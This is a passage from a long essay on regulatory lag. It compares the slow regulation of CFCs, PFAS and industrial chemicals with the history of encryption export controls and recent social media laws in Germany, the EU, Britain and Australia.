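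The timing of DuPont's patents gives this some support. According to Dialogue Earth, the company identified the leading replacement HFC-134a in 1976, patented a process for making it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty.

Ted Parson, who wrote a standard history of the ozone negotiations, disputes the commercial explanation in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). He says DuPont reported in 1979 that substitutes would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research, then stopped work on them and told the EPA the same thing in 1986. He argues that the treaty prompted DuPont's breakthroughs that made substitutes practical, which came from early 1988 onwards. In 1986 the company had endorsed roughly a freeze, and it protested loudly when the negotiators moved to a 50 per cent cut. Parson traces the story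 of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 paper that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival.

James Maxwell had co-written a 1993 paper on the British response in the same journal, but the argument he and Briscoe made in 1997 does not depend on DuPont having had a secret breakthrough. They say only that DuPont had made limited progress and expected to be good at making the rest of it.

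DuPont's commercial motive existed well before 1986. In 1980 it already had its patent and CFC prices were flat, yet it was lobbying against regulation. By 1986 the ozone hole had been discovered and the EPA had renewed its threat of regulation. In June of that year two company scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reran the models with current growth in production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Maxwell and Briscoe report this too. Scientific evidence and the fear of regulation probably persuaded DuPont to stop opposing limits, while commercial interest made it prefer a gradual international agreement.

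Events in 1988 also fit this reading. On 15 March an international panel, whose only industry member had been McFarland, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within about ten days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its CFC profits had risen by 50 per cent in 1987, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, and the EPA expected the five American producers to gain about $7 billion from the shortages the treaty would create. Alternatives for refrigeration were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. A company interested only in short-term profit would have kept quiet and sold scarce CFCs at higher prices. Other governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and Congress taxed some of the windfall.

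The substitutes only partly met DuPont's hopes. Electronics manufacturers started cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed the process so the boards needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost its most profitable remaining customers. Several of the new gases also turned out to be strong greenhouse gases.

### PFAS

PFAS contain carbon-fluorine bonds that almost nothing in nature breaks. 3M began making two of the most common PFAS, PFOS and PFOA, in the late 1940s. It used PFOS-related chemicals in Scotchgard fabric protector, on sale since 1956, and sold PFOA to DuPont, which used it to make Teflon in West Virginia.

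Both companies found signs of harm long before the public did. In 1961 DuPont's toxicologists reported that PFOA enlarged the livers of animals. In 1975 two university scientists asked 3M whether its products might explain the fluorine compounds they had found in samples from blood banks, and the company claimed not to know. In 1978 3M gave the chemicals to monkeys, and those on the highest doses died. In 1981 DuPont tested the babies of women who worked with PFOA and found eye defects in two out of seven. In 1984 it found PFOA in tap water near its factory and did not tell the people drinking it.

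3M told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was in the blood of the general population. After talks with the agency, it announced in May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals, which made up about 2 per cent of its sales. It had mostly done so by the end of 2002. 3M was the only American maker, so its decision ended nearly all production in the country. EPA rules issued in 2002 then required anyone who wanted to start making these chemicals again to notify the agency first.

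PFOA took longer, and a lawsuit brought out the evidence. A West Virginia farmer, Wilbur Tennant, blamed DuPont's waste for the deaths of his cattle, and in 1999 his lawyer, Robert Bilott, sued the company. DuPont had to hand over internal papers, and in 2001 Bilott described them in a letter of more than 900 pages to the EPA. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million in fines and environmental projects for withholding information, then the largest such settlement the agency had won. DuPont also settled with local residents and paid for tests of about 69,000 people. An independent panel used the results to link PFOA to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2006 the EPA persuaded eight companies to give up PFOA voluntarily by 2015.

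The measured delay in regulating PFOS depends on the starting date more than in almost any other case. The first binding rule came two years after 3M's announcement in 2000, but 24 years after the company's own monkey tests and 46 years after Scotchgard first went on sale. For most of that time, 3M held evidence that could have prompted regulators to act.

By then the chemicals had spread far beyond the two companies. Factories, airports and military bases had used them for decades, in products from food wrappers to firefighting foam. Rain washed them from landfills and training grounds into rivers and wells. Officials still lack a full list of the industries that discharge them. PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026) cites two former EPA officials who said the administration had held up a study meant to identify those industries.

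In April 2024 the EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water. The limits were 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, the lowest concentration laboratories could reliably measure, and 10 parts per trillion each for three others. The EPA also limited mixtures of those three and a fourth chemical, PFBS. A water supplier divides the concentration of each by its reference level (10 parts per trillion for the three and 2,000 for PFBS), and the results must add up to no more than one. Water with 8 parts per trillion of one of the three and 9 of another would meet both individual limits but exceed the mixture limit, with a total of 1.7.

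The EPA had listed PFOA and PFOS as candidates for regulation in 2009, so the official process alone took fifteen years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* (2026). The law required the agency to gather health data, order a national round of water testing, formally decide that a limit was worthwhile and consult the public before adopting one.

The rule applies to roughly 67,000 water systems, not to 3M, DuPont or any user of their products. About 87 per cent of these systems serve fewer than 3,300 people. A small town must test its well, report the results and pay for any filters it needs, although it neither made the chemicals nor chose to use them. If the government had acted in the 1970s, it could have negotiated with two firms.

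Some of the 2024 limits cover replacements for the older chemicals. 3M reformulated Scotchgard around PFBS. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, which scientists later found in the drinking water of Wilmington, North Carolina. Having substitutes ready helped the makers give up the old products, but the substitutes also persisted in the environment.

The 2024 limits on PFAS in drinking water were still law in late 2026 but might not all survive. On 18 May 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind every limit except those on PFOA and PFOS, arguing that the previous administration had skipped procedural steps. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) would keep the remaining two but let water systems ask for two more years, until 2031, to meet them. Neither change was final by 21 November, according to Jones's *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026). Water utilities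 and industry groups had already sued over the 2024 rule. In January the appeals court refused the EPA's request to strike down the disputed limits, and it heard arguments in the case on 18 September, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

Many other businesses now have an interest in the outcome. In 2024 the EPA also listed PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up polluted sites. The waste industry sued because the listing exposed landfill operators to claims over chemicals in other people's rubbish, but it lost in August (Quinn, 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation*). The original makers remain the easiest to sue. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion.

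### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Industrial chemicals had no equivalent of the 1938 safety rule for new medicines. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 after several scares, and DuPont helped to write it. DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, sent a senior executive to work on drafts with Congress and the EPA. Shapiro later said that the result was much better than it would have been if the industry had simply fought.

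The Toxic Substances Control Act let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market, including PFOA and PFOS, stay there without testing. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical and hand over any safety data it already had, but most notices included no toxicity tests. The EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might be dangerous or that people had substantial exposure to it, and it often lacked the data to show either. Maxwell and Briscoe therefore overstate the law when they say it required extensive testing of new chemicals.

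To restrict an existing chemical, the agency had to prove an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome adequate remedy. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos and issued it in 1989, but a court struck down most of it in 1991. In forty years the agency restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, including CFCs in aerosols and PCBs, which are oily fluids used in electrical equipment. Monsanto was the only American maker of PCBs. A Swedish chemist detected them in wildlife in 1966, and Congress wrote a ban on them into the Act itself ten years later.

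The agency struggled more with the number of chemicals than with the number of firms. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) quotes risk assessors who said that regulators dealing with hazards one at a time would have to neglect many of them, and lacked the information to pick out the worst. The book is otherwise fairly positive about how the United States had handled risky technologies. It cites estimates that chemicals at work and in consumer products, along with air and water pollution, cause 4 to 10 per cent of cancer deaths, much less than tobacco or diet. Some long delays in regulation may therefore have done little damage, though the book was published before the public learned about PFAS.

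In June 2016 Congress amended the Act by large majorities. The EPA must now make a finding about the safety of each new chemical before a company can sell it, and must keep at least 20 high-priority existing chemicals under evaluation at a time. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. Chemical companies supported the reform partly because more and more states had started to restrict chemicals themselves. The companies wanted the federal law to override state and local laws on the same matter, which is called preemption, and they got some of what they wanted. Airlines and aircraft makers had similar reasons for wanting a federal law in the 1920s.

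In March 2024, 33 years after it lost in court, the EPA used the new powers to ban the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States. Roughly 40,000 of the listed chemicals remain in use. Evaluating them all at a rate of 20 every three years would take about 6,000 years, although most probably do not need a full study.

### Makers, evidence and substitutes

The table measures the lag to the first federal rule on producers both from the first deaths, warning or worrying test and from the year when people outside the industry had strong evidence.

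| Product | American makers | First sign of harm | Strong outside evidence | First federal producer rule | Lag from first sign | Lag from outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | One seller, later four | 1924 | 1965 | 1973 | 49 years | 8 years |
| CFCs in aerosols | About six | 1974 | 1974 | 1978 | 4 years | 4 years |
| CFCs in other uses | Five | 1974 | 1974 | 1988 | 14 years | 14 years |
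| PFOS | One | 1978 | 1998 | 2002 | 24 years | 4 years |

The number of makers does not explain these lags, which range from 4 to 49 years although there were never more than about six American producers. If anything, the two products with a single seller had the longest lags. Having few makers made it easier to stop production once officials had decided to act, or were clearly about to. Five permits covered American CFC production, and talks with one company ended most American production of PFOS.

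Control of the evidence explains more of the delay than the number of firms does. If the count starts from the outside evidence, the lag falls from 49 years to eight for lead and from 24 years to four for PFOS. Most of the important evidence about these two products stayed inside the industry, in Kehoe's laboratory and 3M's files. By contrast, anyone with Lovelock's instrument could measure CFCs in ordinary air, and Molina and Rowland could work out the chemistry without any company's permission. Carmakers likewise controlled how quickly pollution controls advanced until outside firms developed their own, and cigarette companies also kept damaging research to themselves.

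Some of this pattern comes from the choice of dates. Patterson published in 1965, but Henderson had described the danger well forty years earlier, so a different judgement about what counts as strong evidence would change the figures. The EPA did not exist until 1970, so when Patterson published, the government had no agency with the power to ban a fuel. The 1973 rule on unleaded petrol was meant mainly to protect catalytic converters.

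CFCs provide the best evidence on how substitutes affect regulation, because the makers and the science were the same for every use. Aerosol companies had cheap alternatives, and their ban came in four years. Limits on CFCs in refrigerators, whose makers had no cheap alternatives, took ten years longer. But a substitute apparently speeds regulation only if someone with influence gains from it. Alcohol could have replaced lead in petrol in 1923, but Ethyl had no way to profit from it, and regulators did not act until GM needed lead-free fuel for its catalytic converters.

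DuPont was involved in all three products. It made tetraethyl lead and sued to keep it in petrol, and it kept quiet about PFOA in drinking water. It announced a complete withdrawal from CFCs within days of a scientific report by others, and it expected to sell the replacement.

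## Encryption: export controls and software anyone could copy

Only a handful of companies ever made leaded petrol, CFCs or PFAS. Encryption started with a few makers, spread to thousands of programmers, and now depends for most people on a few very large companies. The United States restricted exports of cipher equipment in the 1950s, about twenty years before businesses began buying encryption for their computers. The regulatory lag counted from those first sales is therefore negative, so it is more useful to ask whether the old rule still worked as the number of makers grew.

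Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra bit (binary digit) in it doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A computer that tests a billion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in 18 minutes. Trying every 56-bit key would take it more than two years, and trying every 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe.

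Governments cared about encryption because they read other countries' messages. Allied codebreakers had read German and Japanese traffic during the Second World War, and afterwards the United States put cipher machines on its list of munitions, alongside guns and tanks. Exporters needed a State Department licence, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on whether to grant it. These rules applied to producers, and Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. France also regulated users, restricting domestic use until the late 1990s.

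### A few hardware makers and a 56-bit key

Until the 1970s encryption mostly meant machines, and governments bought most of them. The Swiss company Crypto AG supplied more than a hundred countries. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly bought the company and rigged many of its machines so that they could read the customers' messages. Because they owned a leading supplier, the agencies had little need for regulation. Journalists published the full story only in 2020.

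Banks then began sending money by computer, and in 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher that any American business could use. IBM offered one. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted a 48-bit key and IBM wanted 64 bits, and they settled on 56. The Bureau adopted the 56-bit version as the Data Encryption Standard in 1977.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, researchers at Stanford, objected that the cipher's key was too short. A machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every key in about 20 hours. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, which the NSA could afford but a criminal could not. The cipher was otherwise strong. IBM's designers had protected it against a method of attack that outside researchers did not publish until about 1990, and had kept the method secret at the NSA's request. By 1998 computers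 were so much cheaper that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

The government had influenced the strength of most commercial encryption by negotiating with one company. It had less success with university researchers. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line, and researchers at MIT soon published another. An NSA employee wrote to a professional society in 1977 to warn that such papers might break the export rules, but the researchers kept publishing. Any competent programmer with access to the journals could then write strong encryption software.

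### PGP and the Clipper chip

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, in 1991. A Senate bill had proposed that communications companies ensure the government could read their customers' messages, and he wanted people to have an alternative before anything like it passed. Friends posted the program on electronic bulletin boards, and copies soon reached other countries.

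The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting munitions without a licence, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. He was easy to find because his name was on the program, but jailing him would not have removed the copies already on computers abroad. The same problem now arises with downloadable AI models. The export rules also did not cover printed books, so his supporters published PGP's source code (the text a programmer writes) on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

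Law enforcement agencies had meanwhile worried about a more conventional product, a $1,200 device AT&T announced in 1992 that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted the call. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced that AT&T would use a new NSA design, the Clipper chip. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. When two devices connected, they agreed on a new key for that call. Each chip then encrypted the call key with its permanent key and transmitted the result in a short block of data. Police with legal authority could collect the two halves, decrypt the block to get the call key, and listen.

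The scheme was voluntary. Officials hoped that government purchases would make Clipper phones cheap and common enough for everyone else to adopt them. But the cipher was secret, so outsiders could not check it, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the American government held. In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the plan.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's laboratories, found a flaw in the Clipper chip. Each message carried a data block that let the government decrypt it, and the receiving chip checked that the block was genuine with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. By trying random blocks, Blaze could find a fake that passed in about 42 minutes on average. A user could therefore use the government's strong cipher while blocking its access. The Justice Department was the only large customer, and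 by 1996 the chip was irrelevant.

The same officials did much better with telephone companies. In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required carriers to build their networks so that police with a court order could tap them. It authorised $500 million to help them pay for it. Carriers did not have to decrypt anything unless they had supplied the encryption and had the means to undo it. There were relatively few important carriers, and none of them could move its network to Switzerland. So within two years the government got its way with the networks and failed with the equipment people plugged into them. I would hesitate to

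 credit the number of makers alone, because the telephone law was compulsory and Clipper was not.

### Source code in court

The export rule still bound companies with products to sell. Netscape offered its web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 computers. IBM's Lotus Notes, an office email program, used 64-bit keys abroad but enclosed 24 of those bits in a form only the NSA could decrypt, so the agency had to guess only the other 40. Swedish officials, who used the program, were unhappy when they learned of this in 1997.

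Encryption offers a clean comparison between many makers and few. Under the same export rule in the same decade, the government held down the strength of encryption in large firms' mass-market products, while PGP spread at full strength. The rule worked fairly well on people who used whatever came with their computers, but it didn't stop those who sought out strong encryption.

In 1992 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government cannot require permission to speak. The rules treated print and software differently. In 1994 the department had allowed exports of a textbook on cryptography but refused to allow exports of a disk containing the book's code.

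Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and again in 1997, and a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The full court then decided to rehear the case and withdrew that opinion. The government changed the regulations before the court could rule, so the case left no binding appeals court precedent.

The government had been loosening its export controls in steps. In late 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Officials dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 they allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and let people post publicly available source code online if they notified the government.

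The litigation was one reason, and the software industry's lobbying was probably a bigger one. American companies could show that foreign rivals were selling encryption that they themselves could not export. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reports that in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The large number of foreign makers was the best argument the few large American firms had against the controls.

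The weak export versions were still a security risk in 2015, when researchers found that many websites supported export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

### The 2016 survey

Schneier and colleagues repeated the count seventeen years after the first, when American and British officials were again discussing compulsory access to encrypted data. They found 865 products from 55 countries. The United States had 304, Germany 112 and Britain 54, and countries as small as Belize and Estonia had at least one. Of the 546 products from outside the United States, 44 per cent were free and 34 per cent were open source, meaning anyone could read and copy the code.

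Some makers could also move abroad. Silent Circle, which sold secure phone services, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it the same year, and others continued it in versions from France, Germany and Tanzania. The researchers could not identify a country for fifteen of the products.

The researchers concluded that a law in one country requiring a backdoor (a deliberate way around the encryption) would mainly affect innocent people, because serious criminals would switch to a foreign product. The evidence that alternatives exist is strong, and the count is a minimum, since many of the entries came from readers of Schneier's blog. But the researchers counted products rather than users, so a messaging app with a billion users counts the same as a program with fifty. They acknowledged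 that the most widely used products are American, and that people who are not worried about surveillance would keep using them. A backdoor law might therefore still be enough for police interested in ordinary suspects.

### Apple and the FBI

By 2016 a few companies made many of the most important products. Apple and Google supplied the operating systems on nearly all smartphones. That April WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, finished turning on end-to-end encryption for about a billion users. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages. Most people now got strong encryption without choosing it, and governments could send orders to the companies that supplied it.

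In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's locked work iPhone. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses, and it imposed increasing delays between guesses. In February 2016 a magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections. Each guess takes the phone about 80 milliseconds, so the FBI could then have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes.

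Apple refused, arguing that the software would work on other iPhones and that the government would ask for it again. The day before the hearing in March, the Justice Department asked for a postponement, and a week later it said it had opened the phone with outside help. No court settled whether the government could compel Apple. A bill to require companies to decrypt data on a court's order did not advance in Congress that year.

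### Britain's secret order

Britain already had such a power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The company may not reveal that it has received one. Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection in Britain in early 2023, so the rule for producers again came before the product. This optional feature extends end-to-end encryption to most data stored in iCloud, including backups and photos. Without it, Apple holds the keys to this data and can hand it over when the law requires.

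The British government served a notice on Apple in January 2025, two years after the feature arrived. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* says the notice covered users worldwide. *The Washington Post* revealed the notice on 7 February, and later that month Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. American officials objected, and the British government reportedly withdrew the notice and issued a second one covering only British users.

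The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) is the first official confirmation that Apple received a technical capability notice. The government had argued that even confirming this would harm national security. The three judges disagreed on 19 November, partly because they inferred that the government itself had authorised briefings to newspapers, as *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, but a hearing on that should take place in the first half of 2027.

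New users in Britain still could not turn the feature on in late November 2026. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off, though Apple has set no deadline. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judges that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing it. The government did not, as far as outsiders know, gain access to the encrypted accounts, but it prevented millions of people from opening one. A single order could do that because Apple runs the service, but no order could have stopped people from getting PGP, which anyone could copy.

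### The security objection and the police reply

Most computer security experts oppose compulsory access because they do not know how to limit it to the police. Fifteen of them, including Diffie, Blaze and Schneier, argued in 2015 that such a system would make software more complicated and create a store of keys worth stealing. Their case grew stronger in 2024, when American officials said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telephone companies. The hackers reportedly reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, the kind of access the 1994 law requires. That December, officials advised people at risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

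Police and ministers reply that a warrant can give access to any other place. A British government spokesperson told Martin that judges can already authorise access to a suspect's home, parcels or car. Two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services once they knew the police could access one.

The evidence is mixed on whether criminals move to specialist products, as Schneier and colleagues would predict. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging to about 60,000 people, many of them drug traffickers, but it was also a convenient target for French and Dutch police, who broke into its network in 2020. People who share images of child abuse, however, often use ordinary services. In 2023 Meta's platforms sent about 30 million of the 36 million reports that the American clearing house for such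 material received, so police depend heavily on what a few companies can see.

### Scanning messages in the European Union

The European Commission proposed in May 2022 that authorities should be able to order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". A company cannot search end-to-end encrypted messages on its servers, so it would have to check them on the user's phone before the app encrypts them, which is called client-side scanning. The European Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages, and eventually so did the member states, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). In November 2025, after more than three years of failed attempts, the governments agreed on a version that made scanning voluntary, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*.

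Some companies already scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. EU privacy law would normally forbid this, so from 2021 they relied on a temporary exemption. In March 2026 Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, and it lapsed on 3 April. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, had expressed grave concern about losing the reports this scanning produced, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

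In July the EU restored the exemption until April 2028. The version in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) excludes all end-to-end encrypted communications, on the grounds that malicious third parties could abuse any weakening of encryption. France accepted the text so that reports could resume, but objected that the exclusion was very broad, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

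Negotiators are still arguing about the permanent law. According to a German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), at least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and adults grooming children. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval. By late November the two sides had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages.

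Then a leaked document showed that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against the scanning plans, according to Breyer (2026), a campaigner against them, in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that delay was putting children at risk, according to O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

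Supporters can point to the Commission's figures, reported in CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*. The Commission says that over three years, reports of newly created abuse material have risen more than 200-fold, partly because of AI, and reports of grooming have risen twelvefold. Reports also rise when companies search harder, so these figures probably overstate the growth in abuse.

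More than ten years after WhatsApp encrypted its users' messages, the EU still has no binding rule on scanning them. The proposed law would burden everyone who sends a message, and both governments and members of Parliament disagree about whether that is justified. Company lobbying is not the main reason for the delay, and having few companies to regulate has not shortened it. Where companies do scan, the system is workable because there are few of them. Reuter lists only five services that use the temporary exemption allowing scanning: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers. Negotiators plan to finish the permanent law on 8 December 2026. If they fail, the exemption stays in force until April 2028.

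## Social media: a few platforms and billions of users

By July 2010 Facebook had 500 million users, and YouTube and Twitter also had very large audiences. Each company controlled its own servers and could delete a post or close an account within minutes. Officials knew which companies to contact. If having a few identifiable producers were enough to bring early rules, these companies should have faced some by about 2010. But the first broad duties on platforms took full effect in Germany in 2018, and Congress was still debating comparable ones in 2026.

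The lag in regulation is easiest to count from September 2006, when Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over with an email address. That October, Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, killed herself after receiving cruel messages on MySpace from a fictitious boy whom an adult neighbour had helped to invent. Missouri extended its harassment law to electronic messages in 2008, so a rule for users arrived within two years, but the law placed no new duty on MySpace. Rules for drivers and drone pilots also came before rules for manufacturers.

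### Section 230

A law older than any of these companies protected them in the United States. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a libel that a user had posted, because it removed offensive posts and so acted like a publisher. CompuServe, a rival that did not screen posts, had escaped liability in 1991. Removing offensive posts therefore created a legal risk. Two congressmen, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that risk, and Congress passed it as part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the Act's indecency rules, which were meant to protect children, but Section 230 survived.

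Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. Judges have read the first part broadly, dismissing claims that would make a company liable for publishing other people's material. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists defamation, negligence and housing discrimination among the dismissed claims.

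If a user posts a lie about a shopkeeper and the platform leaves it up after she complains, American law lets her sue the user but not the platform. The platform's immunity has exceptions for federal crimes, copyright and, since 2018, some sex trafficking claims. Under an EU directive of 2000, a platform that knew the post was illegal and did nothing would lose its protection from liability.

Partly because of this immunity, platforms became what the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* (2019) calls "a mostly self-policing industry". The immunity also limited what the public could learn, because judges often dismissed suits against platforms before the companies had to produce any documents. DuPont, by contrast, was forced by lawsuits to hand over its papers on PFAS. Since the law already favoured the platforms, their lobbyists only had to stop Congress from changing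 it.

### Germany, the European Union and Britain

Australia passed an early but narrow law in 2015 that let a new commissioner order large social media services to remove bullying aimed at a particular child. Germany went much further. Complaints about online hate speech grew there after about a million refugees and migrants arrived in 2015, and that December Facebook, Google and Twitter promised the government that they would review most reported posts within 24 hours. When testers checked in early 2017, YouTube had deleted 90 per cent of the criminal posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent.

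The German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act on 30 June 2017. It applied to commercial social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. After a complaint, these networks had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and most other illegal posts within a week. Systematic failures could bring fines of up to €50 million. Critics objected that a company could be fined for deleting too little but not for deleting too much.

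The networks also had to publish reports on the complaints they received. For the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000 complaints, while Facebook reported complaints about roughly 1,700 posts. Facebook had made its complaint form hard to find and left out most of the complaints that came through its ordinary reporting tool. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined it €2 million.

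The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, partly to stop its members from each writing a different law. The Act covers online services of all sizes but puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess every year how they might spread illegal content or harm children, and then reduce the risks. They also have to pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission supervises them, instead of leaving this to the country where each has its European office, often Ireland. In April 2023 it named the first 17 platforms and two search engines, whose extra duties began that August.

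The first fine took much longer. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. X's paid blue checkmark misled users and exposed them to scams, and its database of advertisements was unreliable, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). The third breach was that X obstructed researchers who wanted its data. The inquiry had taken two years, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025). X then had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the rest, according to IRIS Merlin's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

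AP warned in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) that the decision could reopen a dispute with Washington over free speech. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country.

In 2017 Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a great deal of material about self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest, killed herself. Britain's government proposed a duty of care for platforms in 2019. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but the regulator, Ofcom, had to write codes of practice first, so the duties on illegal content began only in March 2025 and the duties to protect children in July 2025.

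Ofcom estimates that the British Act covers more than 100,000 services. Some hobby forums closed because the paperwork was too much for their volunteers. In October 2025 Ofcom issued its first fine under the Act, £20,000 against 4chan, an American message board that had ignored its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and has sued Ofcom in an American court.

### User thresholds

Anyone can start a message board, and thousands of people have, so by number of makers social media looks more like compounding pharmacies than airliners. Only its audience is concentrated, on a few platforms. Legislators can regulate those platforms without naming them by setting a user threshold, which also covers any new company as soon as it grows large enough.

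| Law | Threshold | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | 2 million registered users | About 2% |
| EU, 2022 (extra duties) | 45 million monthly users | About 10% |
| Britain, 2023 (strictest category) | 34 million monthly users, or 7 million if users can also share others' posts | About 50% or 10% |
| United States, 2024 (foreign-controlled apps) | 1 million monthly users | About 0.3% |

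A threshold keeps supervision affordable, since the Commission began with 19 services instead of tens of thousands. It also protects small firms, which licensing tended to drive out of the vaccine business, and gives them little reason to lobby against the rule alongside large firms.

But regulators mostly have to rely on the companies' own figures. Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels, reported 41 million EU users in February 2024, slightly too few for the extra duties to apply. Large companies can also be hard to contact. German officials spent months trying to deliver letters to Telegram's office in Dubai before they fined it €5.1 million in 2022.

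### Australia's under-16 rule

In November 2024 the Australian parliament took just over a week to pass a law against social media accounts for children under 16. Since 10 December 2025 platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent such accounts, and they risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The law sets no minimum number of users, and each service has to decide for itself whether the rule covers it (eSafety, *Early days Early Insights*, 2026). In practice eSafety, the regulator, has concentrated on platforms with many under-16 users.

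The companies removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. The regulator's surveys showed a much smaller effect on children. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 per cent just before the rule to 42.1 per cent about three months later, eSafety reported. A separate survey of 898 parents in January found that about seven in ten children who had used Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had an account, according to Shepparton News.

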